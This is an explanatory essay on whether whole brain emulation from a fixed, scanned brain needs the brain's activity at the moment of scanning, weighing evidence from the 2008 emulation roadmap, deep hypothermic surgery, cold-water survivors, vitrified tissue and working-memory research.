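# Whether a brain emulation must capture the brain's activity at the moment of scanning

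## The question in the 2008 roadmap and what a fixed brain loses

Whole brain emulation, also called mind uploading, is a proposed technology that would model one particular brain on a computer in enough detail to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that researchers still start from. It divides the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model. Progress since then has come mostly in small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reproduce some behaviours of worms and some circuit functions of flies, but nothing past proof of concept for mice or humans.

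Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on scans that destroy the brain. A technician first preserves the brain, with chemicals or by freezing, then cuts it into sections tens of nanometres thick and images each one under an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect to which, but not what the neurons were doing, because their activity had stopped before the first cut.

One remedy would be to record the activity before preserving the brain, but nobody can yet do this for a whole brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has recorded single spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and they use calcium imaging, which is too slow to detect many individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording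 in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. It therefore matters a good deal whether an emulation can work without a record of this activity.

### Structure, parameters and dynamical state

A footnote in the roadmap puts the question in mathematical form. Write x(t) for the state of a brain at time t, meaning all the quantities in it that change from moment to moment. Write I for the input from the senses, and f for the rules that carry one state into the next. Then

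x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

and the brain's output at any moment is some function of its state. To run a model like this you need the rules f, and you also need a first value, x(0), to feed into them.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, similarly divide a brain model into state variables, parameters and rules of change. Parameters are the slowly changing properties of cells and synapses that determine how the state evolves, such as the strength of a synapse or its chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives. The dynamical state is the set of fast-changing quantities at one instant, such as voltages, firing patterns, calcium levels and diffusing transmitters. Structure is the physical arrangement that remains when activity stops, from the wiring down to molecules fixed in place.

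Someone who stops a pendulum clock and takes it apart can still measure the pendulum's length (a parameter) and read the hour from the hands, which stay where they were. They can't find out where the pendulum was in its swing. People who think a fixed brain is enough believe that memories and character survive in it, as the position of the hands does in the stopped clock.

A scan shows only structure, so modellers have to infer the parameters from it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this the hardest and least understood problem in interpreting a scan. Silent synapses, for example, look like any other synapse in electron micrographs, but they lack a certain receptor and pass no signal until stimulation switches them on. Recordings from living tissue help, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard them as indispensable for fitting parameters, but the recordings need not all come from the brain being emulated.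 Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how function follows from structure in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger brains. The starting state is a separate problem, because recordings from other animals can't show what this brain was doing when it was scanned.

Read literally, the roadmap's footnote requires a scan to capture the brain's state, because the model must start within a small tolerance of it. But Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, which even three neurons can produce. In a chaotic system, any error in the starting state grows until the model and the original diverge, and no realistic scan could prevent that. They therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something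 the original might have done.

This justifies small errors, but it doesn't obviously justify having no starting state. The difference between a brain holding a telephone number in mind and one holding nothing in mind is presumably much larger than noise, so leaving the activity out needs a separate argument.

### The passage headed "Dynamical state"

Sandberg and Bostrom make that argument in two short paragraphs of a chapter on possible complications. They concede that their scanning methods capture only physical structure. They write that some information may exist only as ongoing patterns of firing, which the scan would lose. Their example is working memory, the information a person holds in mind for seconds while using it. The scan may also miss calcium concentrations, diffusing neuromodulators, and the depletion of synaptic vesicles (the packets from which a synapse releases its transmitter).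 They expect "amnesia of the time closest to the scanning".

Sandberg and Bostrom add that losing brain activity does not seem to prevent function and personal identity from returning. They cite patients who wake from comas and people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered after their brain activity had ceased. The coma cases are weak evidence, since a comatose brain usually goes on producing electrical activity. The near-drownings are directly relevant, but the only source cited for them is a 1991 article in a critical-care nursing journal.

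The chapter ends with a table of thirteen complications, giving informal estimates of how likely an emulation is to need each one and how much trouble it would cause. Sandberg and Bostrom rate the need for dynamical state "very unlikely", the same rating they give to quantum computation in the brain. They call the consequences of being wrong "profound", since most proposed scanning methods would then be useless. They attach no probability to "very unlikely" and don't explain how they arrived at it. Their two paragraphs of discussion give little support for a judgement on which most of their scanning chapter depends.

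Predicting amnesia is consistent with calling the missing information unnecessary under some definitions of success. Sandberg and Bostrom rank success criteria in levels, and the relevant one is "individual brain emulation", which requires that the model's activity resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other brain, and that the model retain *most* of the original's memories and skills. A model that had lost its last ten minutes of memories could still meet this criterion, but it would probably fail a test that required it to finish the sentence the person was speaking when activity stopped.

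The table's entry on synaptic adaptation covers the temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse under repeated use. A synapse can weaken, for example, by running low on vesicles. Sandberg and Bostrom think it "very likely" that an emulation must include adaptation, which would add one to three state variables per synapse. The model therefore needs these variables and the right rules for how they change, but they are willing to give up the value each variable had at the moment of scanning. In effect, they assume that a modeller can fill in some other reasonable value and that the model will then settle into normal activity.

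If scanning a fixed brain isn't enough, few methods remain. An appendix to the roadmap covers two approaches that might keep a brain active during the scan. Non-destructive scanning would image a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom find magnetic resonance imaging the only non-invasive technique workable in principle, but the movement of water in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, over a thousand times coarser than the 5 nanometres they call for. A living brain also moves. In cats, each arterial pulse shifts the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres. A more speculative version would place some 10^12 nanomachines in or on the neurons to record them. In one sketch of such a system, the fibre network would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the brain's blood volume.

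The roboticist Hans Moravec described a scenario of gradual replacement, in which artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece and interact with the remaining tissue in the same way, so the brain's activity never stops. Sandberg and Bostrom think this is technically very complex and unlikely to be the first method achieved. Moravec's scenario can also count as a kind of disassembly, in which a machine takes apart an unfixed brain and emulates it as it goes. None of these methods is close to existing.

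### How fast the lost quantities change

The quantities in question change at very different speeds. The table collects the figures, most of which come from different parts of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

| Quantity | Rough timescale | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ion channels and membrane voltage | 0.1 millisecond for a channel to open; about 1 millisecond for the timing of spikes | Carry the signal itself |
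| Sustained firing patterns | Seconds | Hold working memory |
| Dopamine spreading from a single release | Half-life of about 100 milliseconds | Affect learning at synapses up to 20 micrometres away |
| Vesicle depletion and other synaptic adaptation | Between tens of milliseconds and minutes | Filter signals; perhaps support some priming and habituation |
| Calcium waves in glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) | Seconds or more | Affect nearby neurons |
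| Early chemical changes around a newly strengthened synapse | About ten minutes | Make neighbouring synapses easier to strengthen |
| Gene expression | Minutes to hours | Support lasting changes in neurons |

The lower rows are hard to classify as either state or structure. A ten-minute change lasts far longer than a spike but is brief compared with a childhood memory, and it may consist of altered molecules that are still there when the activity stops.

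### What fixation keeps and what it destroys

How much of this survives depends on the chemistry. In fixation, a technician floods the brain's blood vessels with an aldehyde such as glutaraldehyde, a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and bonds proteins to one another. A cell's contents set into a gel within a couple of minutes after the fixative arrives. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, the technician then pumps antifreeze compounds through the fixed brain and cools it until it vitrifies, or turns into a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals.

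*Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an electron micrograph of a rabbit brain whose fine structure was well preserved after fixation, vitrification and rewarming. Several of the researchers work for organisations devoted to preserving brains, but readers can examine the image themselves. Vitrified brains are kept cold for long-term storage. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* that fixed tissue in fluid can hold its shape for many decades, but some of its molecules gradually stop reacting with the antibodies that researchers use to find them.

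Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, expect aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation to keep proteins, nucleic acids, lipids and carbohydrates roughly where they were. But they say it halts all dynamic activity and dissipates the electrochemical gradients, the differences in ion concentration and charge across membranes that a neuron needs in order to fire. *Biostasis* (2024), a research roadmap for preserving and reviving people, adds that fixation alters the tissue's biomolecular state even while it preserves the shape. No one can currently undo the chemical bonds that fixation forms, so a fixed brain can't start up again. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026), by contrast, researchers vitrified mouse brain tissue without fixative and got it working afterwards. Emulation doesn't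 require the brain to restart, only that the scan can read what is there.

By that test, voltages are lost, since a voltage across a membrane is one of those gradients, and firing patterns and free calcium levels are lost with them. Slower quantities may leave traces. Sandberg and Bostrom list vesicle depletion among the possible losses, but elsewhere in the roadmap they report that electron microscopes can already resolve and count the vesicles in a single synapse, which gives at least a clue to how depleted the synapse was. Phosphorylation, the attachment of phosphate groups that can switch a protein on or off, should mostly survive because the groups are chemically bonded to the protein.

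Any record of this kind will be blurred, because fixation takes a minute or two, during which a neuron can fire many times and the tissue is not in a normal condition. Still, the loss is certain for only part of the brain's dynamical state, mainly the part that was electrical or that depended on ions and small molecules moving freely.

### Three questions in one rating

Sandberg and Bostrom answer several questions at once when they rate the need for dynamical state "very unlikely", and evidence on one question may have little bearing on the others.

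Experiments and medical cases can help show whether long-term memory survives a stop in activity. McKenzie and colleagues think it does, because it rests on stable structures, while short-term recall more likely depends on unstable states that current methods probably can't preserve. Neuroscientists in general are less sure that structure is enough. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them, and the median estimate was around 40% that a preserved brain's structure could in theory yield a successful emulation. This suggests that neuroscientists are less confident than the roadmap's "very unlikely" rating implies, but it doesn't refute the rating, because respondents might have given low figures for reasons unconnected with lost activity, such as doubts about emulation itself.

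Sandberg and Bostrom predict amnesia but don't say how much recent memory a person would lose. The loss would be some seconds if only working memory depends on activity, but it could be minutes or hours if new memories take longer to reach a form that survives. Experiments on retrograde amnesia (the loss of memories from before a disruption) are the relevant evidence on how long that takes.

Measuring a model's memory cannot by itself settle whether the model is the same person as the one scanned. People could deny that it is, even if it remembers everything up to the last second, or accept that it is, even if it has lost a week of memories. Sandberg and Bostrom made personal identity a separate criterion of success and said they would not examine it, so their remark that personal identity returns after coma and near-drowning goes further than the rest of their report.

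## The view that structure is enough: brains that recovered from electrical silence

In their remark about near-drowning, Sandberg and Bostrom briefly make an argument that others have since made at length. If a brain's activity stops and later restarts, and the person still has their memories, the activity can't be what stored them. They must have been stored in something that lasted through the gap, and the obvious candidate is the brain's structure.

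Nectome, a company that preserves bodies and brains with fixatives, relies heavily on this argument. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because people would have little reason to buy preservation if memories were lost when brain activity stopped. Its staff illustrate the alternative with Ted Chiang's story "Exhalation", in which thoughts and memories consist of gold leaves that a stream of air holds in position. When the air stops, the leaves drop, and restoring the pressure doesn't bring the person back. Nectome claims that human brains don't work like this, and that patients have already shown it.

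The argument is appealing partly because it needs no theory of memory. Neuroscientists disagree about what physically stores a memory, but whatever it is, it must have been present in the silent brain of any patient who recovered. A single clean recovery would be enough. Patients who wake up with memory problems are weak evidence against the argument, because a lack of oxygen damages structure too. Since medical cases can't easily refute the argument, the cases offered in its favour deserve strict scrutiny. Most of them come from surgery on the aorta.

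### Stopping the circulation on purpose

The vessels that supply the head branch off the aortic arch, a bend in the body's main artery. Surgeons who repair the arch often have to stop blood flow to the brain, which causes damage within minutes at normal body temperature. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they first cool the patient, usually to 20 °C or below, so that the brain can survive longer without blood flow.

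*Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ziganshin and Elefteriades, 2013) describes how the procedure is done at Yale. A heart-lung machine takes over the circulation and cools the patient to 18 or 19 °C over 30 to 40 minutes, while ice packed around the head helps cool the brain. The team then stops the machine, and no blood flows while the surgeon works. In a series of 394 patients, the stoppage lasted 31 minutes on average and 66 minutes at the longest. The team then restarts the machine and warms the patient over about an hour.

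Cold protects the brain by slowing its chemistry. Each degree of cooling lowers cellular metabolism by 5 to 7%, and at 18 °C the body's metabolism runs at 12 to 25% of its normal rate. Neurons use up their energy more slowly and release less glutamate, a transmitter that lets damaging amounts of calcium into cells when oxygen runs short. The chemistry still continues, so these operations are better evidence about firing patterns, which stop, than about calcium levels or half-depleted vesicles, which may change only slowly in the cold.

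For *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (2001), Stecker, Cheung and colleagues recorded the EEG of 109 patients during cooling. On average, burst suppression, in which short bursts of activity alternate with flat stretches, began at 24.4 °C. Electrocerebral silence, meaning no detectable activity on the scalp recording, began at 17.8 °C. The cortex's response to stimulation of a nerve at the wrist disappeared at 21.4 °C, so the cortex typically stopped responding to this stimulation before the EEG went flat.

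Patients varied widely around these averages. Only 60% were silent by the time they had reached 18 °C or had cooled for 30 minutes, and silence was certain only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. Yale surgeons cool to a target temperature rather than waiting for a flat EEG, so some of their patients probably still had cortical activity when the machine stopped. That activity would have faded without oxygen, but these patients' recoveries are evidence about a shorter period of silence.

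### Whether a flat EEG means a silent brain

A scalp EEG records the summed electrical effect of very many synapses, so it can miss activity in scattered neurons or in small groups deep in the brain. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies of such operations. Surgical teams often counted the brain as inactive if the signal stayed below 2 microvolts for two or three minutes, and they used between 2 and 21 electrodes.

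In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) may have recorded some brain activity during the arrest itself. They enrolled 36 patients and got usable EEG from nine. Three of the nine showed delta waves, the slow waves typical of deep sleep, while no blood was flowing.

This is open to doubt, because the electrodes sat only across the forehead and a single specialist read the traces. All three patients had a flat EEG in the five minutes before the arrest and the five minutes after it, so the waves appeared only while the brain had no blood supply, when one would least expect a cold brain to become active. Movement and equipment can produce artefacts that look like slow waves. Ross and colleagues flagged artefacts in three of the nine recordings, including one of those with delta waves, although that patient's flag applied to the minutes before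 the arrest.

Ross and colleagues also played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones during the arrest. None of the 35 patients they interviewed remembered hearing the words. When asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named those fruits. There was no comparison group who hadn't heard the recording, and many people would name these fruits anyway. Ross and colleagues accept that chance may explain the result.

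Even if the delta waves were real, they would give little support to the idea that activity stores memories, because memories would then have to depend on faint, slow activity that the other six patients apparently lacked.

Temperature is a better guide to what single neurons can do. Girard and Bullier reported in 1989 that neurons stopped being able to fire at around 12 °C on average, even with artificial stimulation, and that some could still fire down to about 4 °C. So a surgical patient's neurons can probably still fire occasionally at 18 °C. Nectome's staff accept this, but reply that isolated spikes can't sustain the brain's ordinary patterns of activity. That seems right for any pattern that needs many neurons to keep exciting one another, which is how people usually imagine activity holding a memory.

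Anaesthetics can suppress the EEG without cooling. Shortal and colleagues (2019) did this to healthy volunteers and found no significant link between the amount of suppression and the drop in a volunteer's performance on cognitive tests. This is weak evidence about where memories are stored, because suppression under anaesthesia is often interrupted by bursts of activity, and a warm brain with a normal blood supply maintains its ion gradients and most of its chemistry throughout.

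### What the surgical patients kept

About 75% of the patients in the 2001 EEG study were aware, oriented and neurologically normal soon after the operation. The patients were already very ill, and several had strokes before or during surgery. Stecker and colleagues followed their rewarming in a companion paper of the same title. The cortex's response to stimulation of the wrist came back first, then burst suppression, and then a continuous EEG. The risk of neurological impairment rose by a factor of 1.56 for each extra degree a patient had to be warmed before the EEG became continuous. Patients who had been colder at the moment of arrest did no better or worse.

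The most often cited study of memory and intellect is *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, by Percy, Widman and colleagues (2009). They wrote to 45 Yale patients in mentally demanding jobs, such as doctors and lawyers, because they expected such people to notice even a small decline. Twenty-nine replied. Their circulation had stopped for 27.4 minutes on average. Each patient and someone close to them, usually a spouse, rated changes since the operation on a scale where 3 meant "not much change". The patients' average was 3.01, against 3.09 for 21 similar patients whose surgery hadn't involved circulatory arrest. The average ratings from people close to the patients were 3.00 and 3.03, respectively.

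The results show almost no change, but the method is weak. The questionnaire went out only after surgery, so it measured people's impressions of change, and the 16 who didn't reply may have been doing worse. Ziganshin and Elefteriades later overstated the study by describing it as an evaluation before and after surgery. Elefteriades, who co-wrote the original study, has long championed the technique.

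In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, Chau, Friedman and colleagues tested patients before and after surgery. Eleven of 29 patients with circulatory arrest got measurably worse, as did 13 of 33 without it, which points to heart surgery in general as the cause. Longer arrests may cause harm themselves. In *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults*, Reich, Uysal and colleagues (1999) found that arrests of 25 minutes or more predicted poorer memory and fine motor control.

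Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, found deficits after shorter arrests too. Four weeks after surgery, about 40% of their 170 patients had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of cognition. The study had no group without circulatory arrest, and the rate is close to what Chau and colleagues saw in both of their groups. The deficit rate was 37.3% in patients cooled below 20 °C and 42.9% in those kept between 24.1 and 28 °C. Going by the 2001 averages, most of the warmer patients would have kept some EEG activity, so they should have done better if silence itself erased memories, but they didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeons kept some blood flowing to the brain, and some of the coldest patients may also have kept some EEG activity.

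None of this tests whether a patient still has a particular memory from before the operation. In a typical memory test, people learn some words and then try to recall them, which shows that the brain can form and retrieve new memories. Percy and colleagues' questionnaire is slightly better evidence about older memories, since a spouse would notice if whole years were missing but could easily miss smaller losses. Ziganshin and Elefteriades report one anecdote about a 78-year-old woman who spelled Elefteriades's twelve-letter name forwards and backwards the morning after her aortic arch was replaced. If she had learned the spelling before the operation and wasn't reading it from his badge, then that particular memory survived.

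### Colder than surgery

In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish radiologist, fell into freezing water while skiing and became trapped under the ice. She breathed from an air pocket for about 40 minutes before her circulation stopped, and rescuers needed roughly another 40 to get her out. Her body temperature fell to 13.7 °C. McGill University attributes her survival to the cold, which had slowed her brain's chemical reactions so much that they needed almost no oxygen. She woke ten days later, paralysed at first. The case report, *Resuscitation from accidental hypothermia of 13.7 degrees C with circulatory arrest* (2000), describes her eventual "good physical and mental recovery". Some nerve damage in her hands and feet remained.

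Nobody recorded her EEG under the ice, but her temperature and the hours she spent without a heartbeat make it fairly safe to infer that her brain fell silent. The larger gap in the evidence concerns her memory, since the report gives little more detail than "good mental recovery."

Doctors have deliberately cooled people further than this. In a 1961 series of 50 patients, five survived neurologically intact after their core temperature fell below 11.8 °C, and the coldest of them reached 4.2 °C. By Girard and Bullier's figures, hardly any neurons could have fired at that temperature. This is better evidence of silence than a flat EEG, though "neurologically intact" is again a coarse description of memory.

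The clearest test of a particular memory comes from rats. Andjus and colleagues reported in 1956 that rats cooled to near 0 °C and then revived still had a maze habit they had learned beforehand, with no significant loss. This fills a gap in the human cases, because the rats were too cold for their neurons to fire and the experimenters knew exactly what they had learned. A maze habit is simpler than a person's memory of a conversation, and a modest loss could have gone undetected. Still, the result would be surprising if stored habits depended on continuous activity.

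Neither the rats nor the patients tell us much about memories from the last minutes before cooling, which may be more fragile.

### Brain tissue that stopped completely

Molecules still move at 0 °C. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, Alexander German and colleagues cooled slices of mouse brain to −196 °C. The slices were 350 micrometres thick and contained the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. The researchers soaked them in increasing concentrations of antifreeze compounds, then cooled them fast enough to vitrify them. Between ten minutes and seven days later, they rewarmed the slices, washed the compounds out and recorded from the neurons.

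The neurons still worked, although nothing had moved in the tissue for up to a week. Spontaneous signals occurred at their synapses as often as in fresh slices. The slices could also undergo long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. About an hour after stimulation, responses at one well-studied synapse were at 138% of their level before stimulation, compared with 158% in untreated slices.

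That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072), but with only seven vitrified slices and eight controls, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction. At a second type of synapse, the vitrified slices showed more potentiation than the controls, 148% against 125%. Some neurons had also become harder to excite. The tissue recovered most of its function but didn't work quite as it had before.

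Whole brains were much harder to preserve. The antifreeze drew water out of them, and with the final protocol they shrank to about 70% of normal mass. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue. The researchers excluded the failures and acknowledge that their whole-brain recordings may show the best cases. They could observe the slices for only 10 to 15 hours, because slices deteriorate after that anyway.

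The main limitation for the question of storage is that the researchers didn't test a stored memory. Potentiation after rewarming shows that synapses can still strengthen, but not that synapses which were strong before vitrification stayed strong. Testing that would have required strengthening synapses beforehand, which the researchers didn't do. They found the overall balance of excitation and inhibition unchanged in the brains that worked, and take this as a sign that synaptic strengths weren't badly distorted. But the overall balance could stay the same even if many individual synapses changed.

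Vitrification may also preserve some fast-changing quantities. When rewarming starts, an ion or transmitter molecule would still be where it was when the tissue turned to glass. The soaking and chilling must have disturbed such quantities a good deal, but it's hard to say how completely.

### From a restarted brain to a scanned one

When a patient warms up, nobody restores the old firing pattern. The brain starts in near silence and returns to normal activity without it. An emulation might do the same if a modeller used each neuron's resting state as the starting state, x(0), and let the model run. These recoveries are good support for Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that some reasonable substitute for the lost values will do.

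A patient's brain, however, restarts as the same living tissue. Its pumps restore the ion gradients and its synapses keep the strengths they had, whether or not anyone understands how. With a fixed brain, a modeller has to supply all of this, so the argument is no longer independent of any theory of memory. Surgeons don't need to know which features of a synapse store a memory, but someone building an emulation does, or at least needs to measure enough features to be sure of including the right ones.

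Structure may also change while activity is off. Kirov and colleagues (2004) chilled slices of mouse hippocampus and saw dendritic spines disappear, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit. When the slices warmed up, the spines came back within minutes, and eventually there were more of them than before. If something similar happens in a cold patient whose memories survive, the memories must depend on something that outlasts individual spines or guides their regrowth. A scan of the cold brain might not show what that is. However, freshly cut slices are damaged, and an intact brain may behave differently. German and colleagues found normal spine density after rewarming, but these may not have been the same spines.

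Nectome responds to these worries by arguing that fixation keeps so many of a cell's molecules that it should capture even mechanisms nobody has discovered yet. There is decent evidence that the proteins survive. Ostasiewicz and colleagues reported in 2010 that tissue that had been fixed and then embedded in wax, a harsh process, yielded about the same proteins as frozen tissue. But this doesn't show whether anyone could work out from those proteins how strongly a given synapse used to respond, and neither does the recovery of patients whose brains were cooled.

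## The view that activity holds something an emulation needs

People who doubt that structure is enough make different claims. Some think a person's most recent memories exist only as activity, so a fixed brain has lost them. Some think a model won't run properly unless it starts in the state the brain was in. Others think modellers need recordings from the living brain to work out its parameters, whatever the brain was doing when its activity stopped. Sandberg and Bostrom accept a version of the claim about recent memories, since they predict some amnesia. But if the claim about the starting state were true, their "very unlikely" rating would be badly wrong.

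### What holds a thought for a few seconds

Neuroscientists have two main accounts of how a brain keeps a telephone number in mind. On the older account, neurons keep firing. Since the 1970s, researchers have found neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that go on firing after a stimulus has disappeared, for as long as the monkey has to remember it. In models of this activity, groups of neurons excite one another, so that the pattern of firing sustains itself. On this account, if something interrupts the firing, the information is lost.

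On the newer account, a burst of firing briefly changes the synapses it passes through, and the changes hold the information while the neurons are quiet. Spikes let calcium into the end of the sending neuron, and while some of it lingers, the next spike releases more transmitter. This effect, called facilitation, fades in about a second. A slower effect called augmentation lasts roughly ten seconds, and nobody understands its mechanism well. If new input reaches the network before the changes fade, the neurons with the strengthened synapses respond most, which brings the memory back. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* cites an experiment by Rose and colleagues that fits this account, in which a magnetic pulse to the head revived the brain activity associated with an item that people were remembering but not attending to.

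The best recent evidence comes from probes that record hundreds of neurons at once. In *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024) showed three monkeys a spot at one of eight positions for a twentieth of a second. About a second and a half later, the monkeys had to look at where it had been. A computer program analyzed the prefrontal firing moment by moment, but could identify the remembered position only intermittently. Informative periods averaged about 190 milliseconds and alternated with uninformative ones of about 150 milliseconds, when firing fell back to its ordinary background rate. During those gaps, the remembered position still affected which pairs of neurons tended to fire within a few milliseconds of each other. Panichello and colleagues take this as a sign that synapses were carrying the memory, and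 conclude that firing and synaptic storage operate together.

They didn't measure synapses directly, and they recorded from one small patch of cortex at a time, so neurons elsewhere may have kept firing through the gaps. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*. In two monkeys doing a similar task, they saw no sign that prefrontal neurons fell silent together. In one trial, the pooled firing of 253 recorded units stayed above its baseline in 57 of 60 consecutive 50-millisecond slices. Information about the position did lapse at times in the prefrontal cortex, but during those lapses neurons in the parietal cortex, further back, lost only about 30% of their tuning to the remembered position. Mozumder and colleagues think the memory is maintained mostly by sustained firing, and that synaptic changes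 may help to preserve it during the lapses.

Working memory is probably lost when a brain is fixed, whether it is held in firing or in short-term synaptic changes. Firing leaves no direct record. A synaptic change might leave one if it involves altered proteins or rearranged vesicles as well as free calcium, but fixation takes a minute or two, and facilitation and augmentation would mostly have faded before the tissue set. The dispute would matter more with a much faster fixative, which might preserve a synaptic memory more or less directly. A memory held in firing would still leave only indirect clues, such as depleted vesicles at recently active synapses.

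The loss is also familiar. According to *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, a demanding enough second task can, within a few seconds, make people lose almost everything they are holding in mind.

### Memories a few minutes old

Losing several minutes would be more serious, and experiments on chilled animals suggest that newly formed memories can be vulnerable. *Deficits in retention and impairments in learning induced by severe hypothermia* (1968) reported that severe cooling impaired retention and learning in mice. Because learning was also impaired, the cold may have harmed their brains in some general way. Still, the rats that Andjus and colleagues cooled to near freezing kept a maze habit they had learned beforehand, so severe cold doesn't erase everything an animal has learned.

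Experiments on rats in the 1970s suggest that the mouse result may not show what a fixed brain would lose. The experimenters gave rats an electric shock to the feet in a particular place, then chilled them. Four hours later the rats still avoided the place, so the memory had survived the cooling. By the next day they behaved as if they had forgotten, but the memory came back when the experimenters cooled them again shortly before a test at 50 hours.

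The recovery was temporary and disappeared if the experimenters waited too long after recooling. In a later study, rats remembered better when their body temperature at testing was 29 to 31 °C than when it was 33 to 35 °C, both one day and seven days after training. One explanation is that being cold had become part of the memory's context, as a smell or a room can, so a warm rat lacked the cue it needed. The experimenters weren't sure of this. Body temperature did not track how much the rats remembered over the first 16 hours, and they suggested that separate mechanisms might explain the early retention and the later recovery.

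Either way, a memory that returns must have been in the brain all along. Some of what looks like erasure in these experiments is therefore failed retrieval, and a scan could in principle contain a memory that the living animal couldn't retrieve. It is uncertain how far this applies to a fixed brain, because the rats may not have been cold enough to silence their brains, in which case their memories never had to survive a complete stop in activity.

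If some memories are easier to recall in the bodily state in which they formed, an emulation started in an unusual state could seem to have forgotten things that are stored in its synapses. A modeller could at least try different simulated conditions.

Chilling an animal also differs from fixing it. A chilled mouse has to keep its new memory through cooling, cold and rewarming, and then finish storing it. Fixation stops the chemistry partway, so a scan only has to capture what is present at that point. Drug experiments give some idea of what that might be. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a review of experiments with drugs that block the production of new proteins. These drugs disrupt the formation of a memory when given during training or soon after, but have no effect on recall when given six days later. A lasting memory thus seems to need proteins that don't yet exist when the event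 happens, and something else has to hold the information until they are made.

Part of what the activity holds is probably molecular. It may include phosphate groups attached to existing proteins and extra receptors inserted into a synapse, and fixation should keep both roughly in place. A sufficiently detailed scan might then recover memories only a few minutes old, even though they had not yet become permanent.

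This would require much more from the scan and the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electron microscopy captures very little molecular information. They see more promise in expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a polymer and label particular proteins before imaging it. Even with a complete molecular map, a modeller would have to know which changes were going to become memories, because many early changes presumably fade. Then either the model would have to simulate the rest of the process, including the making of new proteins, or the modeller would have to work out the end result and write it in. Nobody knows how to do either for a whole brain. Nobody can yet say with confidence how many minutes an emulation would lose. Better molecular scanning could reduce that loss, but probably not eliminate it.

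### Starting a model without the original state

A missing memory is a limited loss, but if a model couldn't run at all without the brain's original state, scanning a fixed brain would be pointless. Whether it can run depends on how errors in its starting values change over time, and for many quantities they shrink.

Take vesicle depletion. Let x be the fraction of a synapse's vesicles that are ready for release, with 1 meaning fully stocked. Spikes arrive at rate r(t), and each uses up a fraction u of what is available. The stock recovers with time constant τ. A standard model of this is

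dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ − u r(t) x

Now run two copies of the synapse with the same incoming spikes, one starting from the true value of x and one from a guess. Subtract one equation from the other, and the difference d between the copies obeys

dd/dt = −(1/τ + u r(t)) d

The difference therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/τ), and incoming spikes make it shrink faster. If τ is 0.5 seconds, at most e^−6, or about 0.25%, of the original difference remains after 3 seconds. A modeller who had wrongly guessed that every synapse was fully stocked would hardly notice the mistake after a few seconds.

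Errors in slower quantities take longer to fade. Augmentation has a time constant of around ten seconds, so about 74% of an error remains after 3 seconds, and it takes a minute to fall to 0.25%. This is inconvenient, but a modeller could run the emulation for a few minutes before relying on its behaviour. Quantities that take hours to settle, such as patterns of gene expression, would be a bigger problem if fixation destroyed them. But changes that last for hours are mostly molecular, and a scan has some chance of detecting the molecules involved.

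A difference in self-sustaining firing can persist. For example, a group of neurons might excite one another strongly enough to keep firing at 20 spikes per second once triggered, but otherwise stay silent. The group is firing in the original brain because the person is remembering a number, but it starts silent in the model. Both states are stable, so running the model for longer does not recover the number. The difference is still 20 spikes per second after 3 seconds, and it will be the same after an hour unless new input switches the group on.

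The model loses only what the pattern was storing at the moment of scanning. It can still run, and it can hold the next number it hears. The loss would be serious if self-sustaining patterns also stored older memories or a person's character, but then patients whose brain activity stopped and later returned should have lost those too.

The more serious weakness in the synapse example is the assumption that both copies receive the same spikes. In a brain, synapses get their spikes from other neurons, whose firing depends on other synapses, so a small error at one synapse can change the input to thousands more. Such errors can grow chaotically, and Sandberg and Bostrom already accept that chaos rules out an exact copy.

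Chaos weakens the case for capturing the original state. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a model grow tenfold every tenth of a second. A model started from a scan that recorded every voltage to one part in a million would then predict the brain's detailed firing for little more than half a second. After that, it would be about as wrong in its details as a model started from a reasonable guess. The captured state would still provide the content of stable patterns, such as the remembered number, because those can survive noise.

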